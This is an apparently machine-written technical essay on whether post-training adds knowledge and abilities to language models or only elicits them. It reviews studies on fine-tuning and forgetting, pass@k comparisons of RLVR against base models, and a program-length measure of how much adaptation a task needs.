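Fine-tuning can also improve a model's use of facts it learned in pretraining. Gekhman and colleagues trained copies of PaLM 2-S, each on one category of fact, and found that maybe-known facts were better training data than highly known facts, the ones the model is surest of. The copy trained on maybe-known facts answered 69.9% of the maybe-known test questions correctly, compared with 60.1% for the copy trained on highly known facts, and did almost as well as that copy on the highly known questions.

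The training and test facts were different, so the second copy had not learned the answers in fine-tuning. It got better at producing facts that the base model produced only some of the time. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that most knowledge comes from pretraining, but that fine-tuning teaches "more than just style or format". This counts against the narrow reading of the hypothesis but is consistent with the wide one, because the base model could already give these answers, though less reliably.

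### How much ordinary post-training damages

The damage in these experiments came from teaching a model thousands of isolated facts, which developers seldom do. OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a wide range of exams. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that RLHF had not significantly affected the model's capability.

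The exam prompts contained solved questions with explanations, which showed the base model how to answer. The comparison is therefore a fair test of what each model could do when well prompted, but it also removes much of the benefit of post-training. A user who typed in only an exam question would have seen a larger difference. Scores on individual exams also moved in both directions, and such changes can cancel out in the average.

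Lin and colleagues compared how two versions of Mistral-7B answered a question about whether Facebook's parent company had changed its name. The base model with the URIAL prompt correctly answered that it was now called Meta, while the official tuned version answered that Facebook had not changed its name. They suspect that the tuned model had overfitted its training data and forgotten the fact. With a single question, it is just as possible that the fact was still in the weights and the model would have answered correctly if the question had been worded differently.

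They also cite earlier experiments in which fine-tuning lowered benchmark scores sharply. Training Llama-13B on one set of machine-written instructions lowered its MMLU score from 42.5 to 30.3. Training it on another collection lowered its score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 36.9 to 2.8. In the second case, the model had probably stopped answering in a form that the test accepted, rather than forgotten how to reason, because many such tasks offer a few fixed choices and even guessing should score higher than 2.8.

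### False answers borrowed from the training data

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, compared two ways of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small correction to it:

new matrix = W + BA

B is tall and narrow, and A is short and wide. At the size Ghosh and colleagues used, B and A together have 65,536 numbers for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, while a full-size correction would have about 16.8 million.

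Ghosh and colleagues trained Llama-2 models on several public datasets and had GPT-4 Turbo grade the answers. Models trained with LoRA on 1,000 examples scored higher for factual accuracy and helpfulness than models fully fine-tuned on 326,000. On medical questions, a LoRA model trained on general examples beat a model fully fine-tuned on 52,000 medical examples. Giving LoRA more data hardly changed its scores. The researchers concluded that the LoRA models relied on pretrained knowledge, and that what the fully fine-tuned models learned from the new data made them less accurate.

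Four experts looked for the source of false or irrelevant phrases in the answers. They traced 87% of 1,000 such phrases from fully fine-tuned models to training examples about a similar concept, compared with 13.9% of 500 phrases from LoRA models. One model's answer about the longest and shortest words in English, for example, included material from training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. This resembles the interference between similar place names. But the experts judged the connections by reading, and nobody retrained the models without those examples to see whether the errors disappeared.

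Some false statements came from imitating the style of the training answers. LIMA's answers are long and detailed, and a Llama-2 model fully fine-tuned on them sometimes began an answer correctly and then added made-up details to extend it. When Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten the training answers, the resulting model made things up less often. Answer length counts as format on any reading of the hypothesis, but here it affected how much of the answer was true.

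LoRA doesn't always protect old facts. Kaplan and colleagues tried it with several sizes of correction, and accuracy on known facts ended between 78% and 84%, close to the results of full fine-tuning. Ghosh and colleagues' LoRA models probably kept their knowledge because they had learned so little from the new data. Ghosh and colleagues limit their conclusions to general-purpose data and accept that specialised fine-tuning may add knowledge and skills. They did not study RLHF, and Meta's chat version of Llama-2-7B did better than any model they tuned.

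### What later models forget

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, measured forgetting in seven newer models with up to 80 billion parameters. They trained each model further on legal or medical data and compared its performance on 28 benchmarks before and after. The training methods were supervised fine-tuning on 60,000 examples and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model.

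After fine-tuning on the legal data, average scores for knowledge and skills fell by 4.3% for the Llama models and 11.3% for the Gemma models, relative to their starting values, while the Qwen models' scores were stable. Most of the loss was in mathematics and programming rather than factual recall. DPO left these scores nearly unchanged.

Fine-tuning changed other things far more than factual knowledge, so a developer who checked only for lost facts would have missed most of the damage. It lowered the Llama models' scores on multilingual tests by 29.4% and made the Gemma models' answers 39.3% less wordy. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data gained 0.4% on a test of general knowledge but lost 16.4% on the multilingual tests.

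Applying DPO after fine-tuning partly restored the mathematics scores. This suggests that the ability had only become harder to bring out, though the preference data may also have retaught some of it. LoRA reduced forgetting here too, but only by reducing what the models learned about law.

All seven models had already been post-trained. Thede and colleagues chose them because companies usually adapt finished assistants, but some of what the models lost may therefore have been learned during earlier post-training rather than pretraining.

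### Whether facts stay in the same place

If post-training mostly leaves knowledge alone, a model should store its facts in the same places before and after. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested this with pairs of true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France":

1. Have the model judge the true statement, and record its internal state at every layer and token.
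2. Have it judge the false statement.
3. Repeat step 2, but replace the state at one layer and token with the one recorded in step 1.
4. Measure how far the replacement moves the model from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

A large effect suggests that the model holds some of the relevant knowledge at that place. Du and colleagues repeated the procedure for every layer and token and averaged the results into a map. The maps for the base model Llama-3.1-8B and its post-trained versions were almost the same, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.998 on seven sets of statements, one of which came from the post-training data.

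The correlations slightly overstate how similar the maps are. Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, so the two agree automatically wherever both effects were weak. Averaging over many statements would also hide changes to a few facts. And two models could store different facts in the same places, so the result is better evidence that fine-tuning preserved where facts are stored than that it preserved the facts themselves.

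Du and colleagues examined the contents more directly by moving internal states between a base model and its post-trained version. The base model's states nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse transfer often failed. Post-training had evidently kept the old representations usable and added new ones. The new representations need not contain new facts, since they could represent the same facts differently.

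### Why the knowledge claim usually holds

Zhou and colleagues wrote that models learn their knowledge "almost entirely" in pretraining, which has held up well as a description of ordinary practice. But fine-tuning can add facts. When fine-tuned, Llama-3 8B learned dozens of news events, and a model with only 1.5 billion parameters learned a million invented locations.

How much factual knowledge fine-tuning adds depends partly on the amount of data and partly on what developers include in it. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) calls supervised fine-tuning a poor way to add knowledge because a model needs a lot of evidence to learn a new fact reliably, and fine-tuning is small compared with pretraining. The same paper compares ways of limiting the facts in fine-tuning data to those the base model can support, so that training encourages less guessing. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta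 similarly kept Llama 3's fine-tuning examples in line with what the model had learned in pretraining. If such a model shows few facts that its base model lacks, one reason is that the developers tried to leave new facts out.

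## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

RLVR can produce large gains without giving a model facts to memorise or solutions to copy. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems, and its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 34.5% to 74.4% within 150 training steps. Zhou and colleagues had proposed their hypothesis in 2023, when post-training mostly meant teaching a model to chat. Because a change of tone can't explain a doubled mathematics score, results like this reopened the question of whether post-training adds abilities or only makes existing ones reliable.

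### Solving a problem once in 200 attempts

To tell these explanations apart, researchers compare the models' pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves problem A once in 200 attempts on average and never solves problem B, and reinforcement learning raises its success rate on both to 50%:

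| Attempts (k) | A, before training | B, before training | Either, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0% | 50% |
| 16 | 7.7% | 0% | over 99.9% |
| 256 | 72.3% | 0% | over 99.9% |
| 1,024 | 99.4% | 0% | over 99.9% |

The improvements on A and B look almost the same with one attempt. With 1,024 attempts, the base model catches up on A but not on B, so only the improvement on B is evidence of a new ability.

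To estimate pass@k, researchers draw n responses, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k responses picked at random from the n would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one of 200 responses is correct, the estimate of pass@100 is 50%, because a random selection of 100 responses has a 50% chance of including the correct one.

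Even 1,024 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of about 0.3%.

### The base model catches up

Yue and colleagues compared base models with their RLVR versions at large values of k, the number of responses sampled per problem. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with k up to 1,024. Each base model and its RLVR version got the same prompt, without worked examples. The researchers also tested programming and questions about images, using starting models that already had some post-training.

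The RLVR models were ahead with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Even RLVR models that began nearly 30 points ahead on AIME 2024 eventually fell behind. The 7B base model solved 23 of that exam's 30 problems at least once, while its RLVR version solved 19, all among those 23.

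In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues followed one model through training with GRPO:

| Training steps | New competition problems, pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

They concluded that RLVR makes a model find correct solutions more often but narrows the range of problems it can solve. The evidence supports the first claim well, but the narrowing depended on how long training lasted. After 150 steps, pass@256 had hardly changed, and three of the five other algorithms they tried matched or slightly exceeded the base model on the new competition problems.

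Yue and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k stayed well above the base model's across the whole range of k. If pass@k at large k measures ability, this fine-tuning added abilities and RLVR did not, so the results support the abilities claim for RLVR but count against it for fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions.

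### Lucky guesses

A model given a thousand attempts at an AIME problem may reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as successful only if the reasoning was also correct. By this measure, a 32B model trained with DAPO scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

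Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the solutions to the GSM8K problems that each model solved in under 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one properly reasoned solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the RLVR model to 23 of its 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems and the RLVR model for 4 of 6. The base model also caught up with the RLVR model in programming, where guessing hardly ever works because a program has to pass a set of tests.

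These checks covered few problems, but guessing probably doesn't explain the whole crossover. Wen and colleagues checked far more solutions, but they used an 8-billion-parameter model to do it. The model graded the reasoning for completeness as well as accuracy, and it may have marked down a base model's untidy working.

Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning. GRPO scores each response by subtracting the average reward for the same question and dividing by the standard deviation, then reinforces responses with positive scores. Suppose 20% of a model's responses reason correctly, and that correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 10% of the time. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average is 0.26 and its standard deviation 0.44. Correct reasoning then gets an average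 score of (0.9 − 0.26)/0.44, or about +1.5, and faulty reasoning gets (0.1 − 0.26)/0.44, or about −0.4. Training therefore favours correct reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. But the calculation assumes that the model already reasons correctly some of the time, so it describes eliciting an existing ability at least as well as learning a new one.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) criticizes pass@k because, at large k, it counts a problem solved by one lucky attempt the same as one the model solves reliably. The paper proposes counting a problem as solved only if some minimum share of attempts succeeds. This is closer to what a user needs, but it can't show whether training made a rare success common or made success possible for the first time.

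### Longer training

Yue and colleagues' training runs were fairly short and mostly covered one subject at a time. *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, argued that prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve problems that the starting model fails to solve even when sampled many times. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and periodically reset the reference so that the model could keep changing.

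Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had worked on ProRL, tested its models more thoroughly in *The Invisible Leash?*. They sampled up to 16,384 responses per question and checked which questions each model solved at least once. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model did not, but it failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Both solved another 2,388.

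Accuracy on a single attempt can be misleading. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, it was 96% for ProRL and 12% for the starting model, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. These are the best candidates for new abilities, though the starting model might have caught up with more attempts. DeepSeek had also already fine-tuned the starting model on R1's solutions, so the comparison can't show what came from pretraining.

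Some of the 48 gains and 175 losses must be due to chance, because a model can solve a very hard question in one set of attempts and miss it in the next. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so the imbalance is probably real.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain how a model can lose solutions while learning new ones. During training, a model typically answers each problem eight times. If one answer is right, its success rate is probably somewhere near 1 in 8, which makes the chance of a success in 256 attempts

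1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶ ≈ 100%

More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it does make the solutions the model is already most likely to produce even more likely, so rarer ones disappear. In their experiment, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training problems raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had failed eight times out of eight, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is surprising because, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, a model that never succeeds has no correct solution to reinforce. But Chen and colleagues gave wrong answers a reward of −1, so training made those answers less likely and left more probability for others.

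A refined version of this method matched or beat the base model at 256 attempts on all four benchmarks. The margin was at most 0.4 points on three of them and three problems out of 30 on AIME 2025. RLVR therefore doesn't have to narrow the range of problems a model can solve, but the evidence that it widens that range on ordinary mathematics is still limited. Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail 256 times in a row 60% of the time, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of these.

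### Learning to combine skills

Ordinary mathematics problems make poor tests of new abilities because nobody knows exactly what the base model saw in pretraining. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used made-up functions on strings of letters instead. One function might reverse a string and another double each letter, so applying both to "cat" gives "ttaacc". The model first learned the individual functions by ordinary next-token training. Reinforcement learning then taught it to apply one function to the result of another, in combinations it had not seen.

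The skill extended to chains of more than two functions, although training included none that long. It also transferred to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. Reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to combine them, so the training problems had to require combining functions.

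Yuan and colleagues argue that the earlier pass@k results came from tasks the base model already did well on given enough attempts, so a new ability would have been hard to detect.

Other experiments suggest that learning to combine skills is harder than this. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, often to over 69% accuracy, but they usually still failed problems that needed two of the skills together. This agrees with the result for single functions. *Select and Improve* (2026) conflicts more directly with Yuan and colleagues. Reinforcement learning taught its model to solve problems with three to five parts only if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without them, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part. One possible reason is that Yuan and colleagues started with short combinations, which a pretrained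 model may already get right occasionally, whereas a model that never solves a three-part problem gets no reward to learn from.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes a position between the two sides, arguing that RLVR makes individual steps more reliable, which makes long solutions possible. If a solution has 30 independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 70% to 97% increases the chance of completing it from about 1 in 44,000 to 40%. A test with 1,024 attempts would nearly always show such a problem as unsolved before training and solved afterward, although the model could already do every step. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on whether "ability" refers to the steps or to the whole solution.

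### A word, a wrapper and a sharper distribution

The most detailed evidence for elicitation in 2026 comes from attempts to reproduce the effect of RLVR without the training. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the base model Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems. RLVR raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, but with 256 attempts, the base model scored 61.6% and the RLVR model 61.4%.

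The RLVR model nearly always began its solutions with "Alright". When Zhang and colleagues made the base model start with that word, its accuracy rose to 13.2%, closing about a third of the gap between the two models. The word contains no mathematics, so the ability behind this improvement must already have been in the base model. Most of the remaining gap came from a small share of later tokens, as in the token-swapping experiments described earlier. Inserting "Wait" by fixed rules, to imitate the RLVR model's self-checking, made the base model much worse. The RLVR model had evidently learned when to check, which is harder to imitate.

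RLVR might also do nothing more than make likely responses likelier. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) tested this by sampling from the base model in proportion to a power of each response's probability:

new probability of a response ∝ (base model's probability)^α

If one whole response is twice as likely as another, setting α to 4 makes it 16 times as likely. The method needs no training, and it nearly matched GRPO on tasks like those in GRPO's training data. Sharpening worked less well for Zhang and colleagues, raising Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RLVR raised it to 84.4%. On AIME, sharpening brought no consistent gain. The sharpened model also reached the length limit without an answer more often, so a longer limit might have helped. Still, RLVR seems to favour correct responses in a way that the base model's probabilities can't fully reproduce.

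Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined the internal features of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The features that GRPO had strengthened most were mainly for formatting, such as breaks between steps and the markers around an answer. Adding these features to the starting model's internal state raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly marked from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Accuracy changed much less when answers counted without the markers, so most of this early gain came from presentation. Another 2,000 training steps did improve the mathematics, raising accuracy with or without markers from 30.0% to 40.8%.

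Du and colleagues also tested a second model on 29 GSM8K problems that it got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts each. However, school problems are an easy test, and the base model's attempts at these succeeded 23.5% of the time on average.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features that were inactive early in reinforcement learning and active by the end, and treats them as evidence of new reasoning behaviour. But a feature may also become active because the model more often writes a kind of text that it could already produce but seldom did.

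### Shortcuts the starting model did not find

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning adds abilities comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on an artificial language, so they knew exactly what its pretraining contained. Each rule of the language replaces a short string with a single letter, such as "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". The pretraining text applied one rule at a time.

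During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a target letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time would exceed this limit, so the model had to merge steps, for example by replacing "bae" directly with "a" instead of going through "bc". The reward depended on the final letter and the layout of the steps, so it did not directly encourage shortcuts.

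The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems of that difficulty within 16 attempts. The model first got better at single steps, then began to merge them, and later reused the shortcuts it had found. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful solutions worked faster at first but soon levelled off. Fine-tuning trains the model to copy everything in a successful solution, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm, while GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, also discourages steps that are common in failed attempts.

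How many shortcuts the model found still depended on the pretraining text. When that text contained many reductions but rarely several in a row, the model found few shortcuts during reinforcement learning. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning assembled procedures from components the base model already had.

They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on logic circuits. They first fine-tuned the model to simplify a circuit one gate at a time. It then solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the length limit, but rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with only 16 attempts each. It also correctly applied a kind of shortcut that training had never required, in 7 of the 9 circuits where this was tested.

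These are new abilities if we judge a model by what it can solve in a practical number of attempts. But the result depended on the length limit. With more room, the starting model could presumably have solved many of the longer circuits one gate at a time, so it gained a more efficient way to do something it could already do. The first round of fine-tuning may also have made Qwen less likely to take shortcuts. The experiments show that reinforcement learning can build procedures that the starting model practically never uses, but they don't show how often this happens when developers train large models on ordinary problems.

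### Why Lambert accepts elicitation but rejects the hypothesis

In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert argues that post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviour already in the base model. Lambert compares it to Formula 1, where teams start the season with a new chassis and engine, then make the car much faster by improving its aerodynamics and other systems. OLMoE's developers raised the small open model's average score on their post-training tests from 35 to 48 while leaving most of its pretraining unchanged.

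Lambert sees the success of reinforcement learning as the best support for this view. Developers once fine-tuned models on millions of worked solutions, and now get better results by letting a model try different approaches to a few thousand problems. But counting only the problems understates how much data reinforcement learning uses, because the model learns from many responses to each one. Yue and colleagues used only 2,000 problems, but they trained for 450 steps, with 128 problems per step and eight responses to each problem, which produced about 460,000 responses.

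Lambert nevertheless calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong. A few thousand examples can change a model's style and raise its scores on chat benchmarks, but those gains don't always carry over to harder tasks. Reinforcement learning can get a base model to write long chains of reasoning and score higher on many reasoning tests. Lambert thinks this change is far from superficial, even if the behaviour was latent in the base model. This objection applies mainly to the narrow reading of the hypothesis, and Lambert's own position is close to the wide reading.

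### How a rare answer becomes common

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, put the elicitation view into mathematical form. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the base model looks for the probabilities q(y) that maximise

Σ q(y) R(y) − β Σ q(y) ln [q(y) / p₀(y)]

Here y is a response, R(y) is its reward, and p₀(y) is its probability under the base model. The second sum is the KL divergence from the base model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The probabilities must add up to 1, so we add a Lagrange multiplier, λ, and set the derivative for each response to zero:

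R(y) − β ln [q(y) / p₀(y)] − β − λ = 0

Solving for q(y) gives

q(y) = p₀(y) × exp[R(y) / β] / Z

Z contains the terms that are the same for every response and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best model under this objective therefore multiplies the base model's probability for each response by a factor that depends only on that response's reward.

Suppose the base model gives the right answer to a question 1% of the time, one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, and other wrong answers the rest of the time. The right answer earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0:

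| β | Right answer | Common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.0% | 60.0% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 56.4% |
| 0.25 | 35.5% | 39.1% |
| 0.2 | 60.0% | 24.3% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 0.3% |

The wrong answer starts out 60 times as likely as the right one, so the right answer overtakes it when exp(1/β) exceeds 60, or when β is below about 0.24. Near that point, a slightly weaker penalty makes a large difference. This can look like sudden learning, although training has only reweighted answers the model could already produce.

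Real training may not reach the ideal result that the formula describes. An answer with a probability of one in a million is still possible, so in theory a small enough β would make it dominant. But a training run that samples 160 answers to the question has only a 0.016% chance of producing that one, and it can't reinforce an answer it never produces.

The formula may understate what training can do because it treats each response separately, while a network uses the same weights for every question. Training on easy problems can therefore make solutions to harder ones more likely, even if the model has never produced those solutions. This could explain the shortcuts that Abdulsalam and colleagues found. If developers drop the penalty, as Yue and colleagues did, the formula no longer determines how far the model moves from its base.

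### What a model can reach in practice

A language model gives nearly every possible text some probability, so Li and Liu ask what it can produce within a realistic budget of sampling, search and training. They call this set its accessible support. Elicitation changes the probabilities within the set, and creation adds to it. They distinguish four regimes:

| Regime | What the base model does | What it takes to get the behaviour |
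|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Already produces it often | Examples or preferences that make it consistent |
| Tail reweighting | Produces it rarely, but within a realistic number of attempts | A reward that picks out the rare successes |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Would need a series of unlikely intermediate steps | Search, feedback on steps, tools or interaction with an environment |
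| Unsupported | Gives it no probability | New information, such as more pretraining or other data |

Most of what a chat model learns about format belongs in the first regime, and most of the RLVR gains that Yue and colleagues studied belong in the second. The shortcuts in the artificial language look most like the third, but the model learned them through ordinary GRPO, without search or tools. The easier problems that made up 60% of the training mix may have been enough to get it across the barrier.

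Whether training counts as eliciting an ability or creating it depends on how many responses are sampled. The same training run could count as elicitation for a researcher who samples a thousand responses and as creation for a user who samples only two. A claim that training created an ability therefore means little unless it specifies the number of attempts.

Li and Liu also argue that the type of training doesn't by itself show whether a model has gained abilities. Supervised fine-tuning can expand what a model can do if the examples come from a stronger model or from a search, and reinforcement learning can leave what it can do unchanged. A better score alone doesn't show that a model has gained abilities either.

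Some AI models now prove theorems that appear in no training text, but a new proof doesn't show which stage of training gave the model the ability to find it.

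## Measuring superficiality by program length

Researchers have measured adaptation in training examples, prompt tokens, retrained layers and sampled responses, which are hard to compare. In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Vergara-Browne and colleagues convert several of these units into a single one, the length in bits of a program that gets a model to do a task.

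### The hypothesis as a claim about programs

They define a task by its possible inputs and outputs, how likely each input is, and a function S that scores an output. For school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and S is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score is its average over the inputs:

score(P) = E[ S(x, P(x)) ]

Task complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score δ:

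C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

Such a program must contain everything it uses. To solve 90% of school mathematics problems, it would have to process English, plan a solution and calculate the answer, so it would presumably be very long. A second version of the definition gives the program a pretrained model's weights, θ, without counting them in its length:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }

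The information a model contains about a task is the difference in length between the shortest program that performs the task without the model and the shortest that performs it with the model. If those lengths were 10 billion bits and 5,000 bits, the model would supply nearly all the information needed. Under this measure, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks need a long program without the pretrained model but only a short one with it.

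The definition extends Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Vergara-Browne and colleagues added the range of inputs and the target score because a task can have endless inputs, and a program can be useful without getting them all right.

### How to count the bits

They treat Python and all its libraries as part of the machine, so a program's length is the size of its script plus any data or weights it loads. They wrote programs for three kinds of adaptation. Some store a compressed prompt and place it before every question. Others store compressed training examples, fine-tune the model on them and then answer the questions. The rest store a small set of trained weights and add them to the model.

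The compression uses the model's own predictions. In arithmetic coding, a token to which the model gives probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits, so text that the model predicts well takes less space. A token with a probability of 50% takes 1 bit, and one with 0.1% takes about 10. At an average of 2 bits per token, LIMA's 750,000 tokens would take about 190 kilobytes. The training programs decompress one batch, train the model on it, and use the updated model to decompress the next, so examples take fewer bits as the model gets better at predicting them.

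Added weights usually take more space. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count 16 bits for each number in a LoRA correction. Ghosh and colleagues used 65,536 numbers for a single matrix, which comes to about a million bits at that rate. A variant called Bayesian-LoRA also learns how many numbers to use and how many bits each one needs.

No general method can calculate task complexity. To prove that a program is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter one, but some of those run forever and there is no general way to tell which. Each measured length is therefore only an upper bound on the task complexity, and someone may find a shorter program with the same score.

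### What a few hundred bytes can do

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two versions of Olmo3 (7 billion and 32 billion), all taken from the end of their first stage of pretraining. They tested the models on school mathematics (GSM8K), following exact instructions such as avoiding commas (IFEval), and translation from English to French. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

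| Model | Test | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | School mathematics | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | School mathematics | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | Translation | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.43 BLEU |

Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems, and Olmo3-7B scored 22.63 in translation. Olmo3-32B reached 72.2% with a 545-byte program, and a program almost 280 times as long added only 6.2 points. On IFEval, all three models reached their best scores with programs of little more than 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes).

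This is strong evidence for the wide reading of the hypothesis. A few hundred bytes can't hold a French dictionary or a method for solving word problems, so nearly everything the adapted models used must already have been in their weights.

The exact lengths of the shortest programs mean less, because most of their bits are code. The script that runs a prompt takes 3,704 bits. If the two shortest programs in the table used prompts, as most programs of about that length did, their compressed prompts took up only 654 and 288 bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove that switching to another programming language or set of libraries changes task complexity by at most a fixed amount, whatever the task. But a change of a few thousand bits, which would hardly affect a program of several megabytes, could double the length of these programs.

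Prompts gave the best scores among the shortest programs, stored examples among medium-length ones, and added weights among the longest. Combining stored examples with a few trained weights did not improve on these results.

The other half of the hypothesis, that these tasks need long programs without the model, is mostly an assumption. Vergara-Browne and colleagues chose tasks for which this seemed plausible, but they had no good way to estimate how long the shortest such program would be. When they applied their methods to an Olmo3-7B network with random weights, the best mathematics score was 1.1%. A short program without pretraining therefore seems unlikely, but a failed search can't prove that none exists.

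### How loose the bounds are

Other experiments suggest that much shorter programs exist. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train 13 numbers (26 bytes). Fixed random matrices and the model's own weights determined how those numbers changed the network. This training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers raised it only to 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that a reward, unlike an example alone, shows which features of a response matter.

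The starting model was already an assistant, so the result doesn't show how little a base model needs. The gain also depends on the starting score. In a second experiment, with harder training problems, Morris and colleagues used another team's figure of 88.2% for the same model before training, and training 13 numbers raised that only to 91.8%. Part of the larger gain in the first experiment may therefore have come from fixing how the model responded to one test setup. A complete program would also need code. The LoRA script of Vergara-Browne and colleagues takes 8,376 bits, 40 times as many as the 13 numbers.

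*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a similar pattern across several model families. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

Counting 16 bits per number also seems far too generous for ordinary LoRA. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, compressed finished LoRA corrections and measured how much of the benefit survived:

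retained gain = (base model's loss − loss after compression) / (base model's loss − loss before compression)

The loss measures how badly a model predicts held-out examples. If it is 1.0 for the base model, 0.6 with the full correction and 0.64 after compression, 90% of the gain remains. For the same mathematics data, keeping 90% took 0.41 bits per number on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At those rates, LoRA programs could be roughly 15 to 40 times shorter. The difference between the two models also shows that the amount of new information in a dataset depends on the model that learns from it.

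*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured how much information LoRA corrections can store by training them to memorise random text. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a correction stored about 2 bits per parameter, though its true capacity may be higher.

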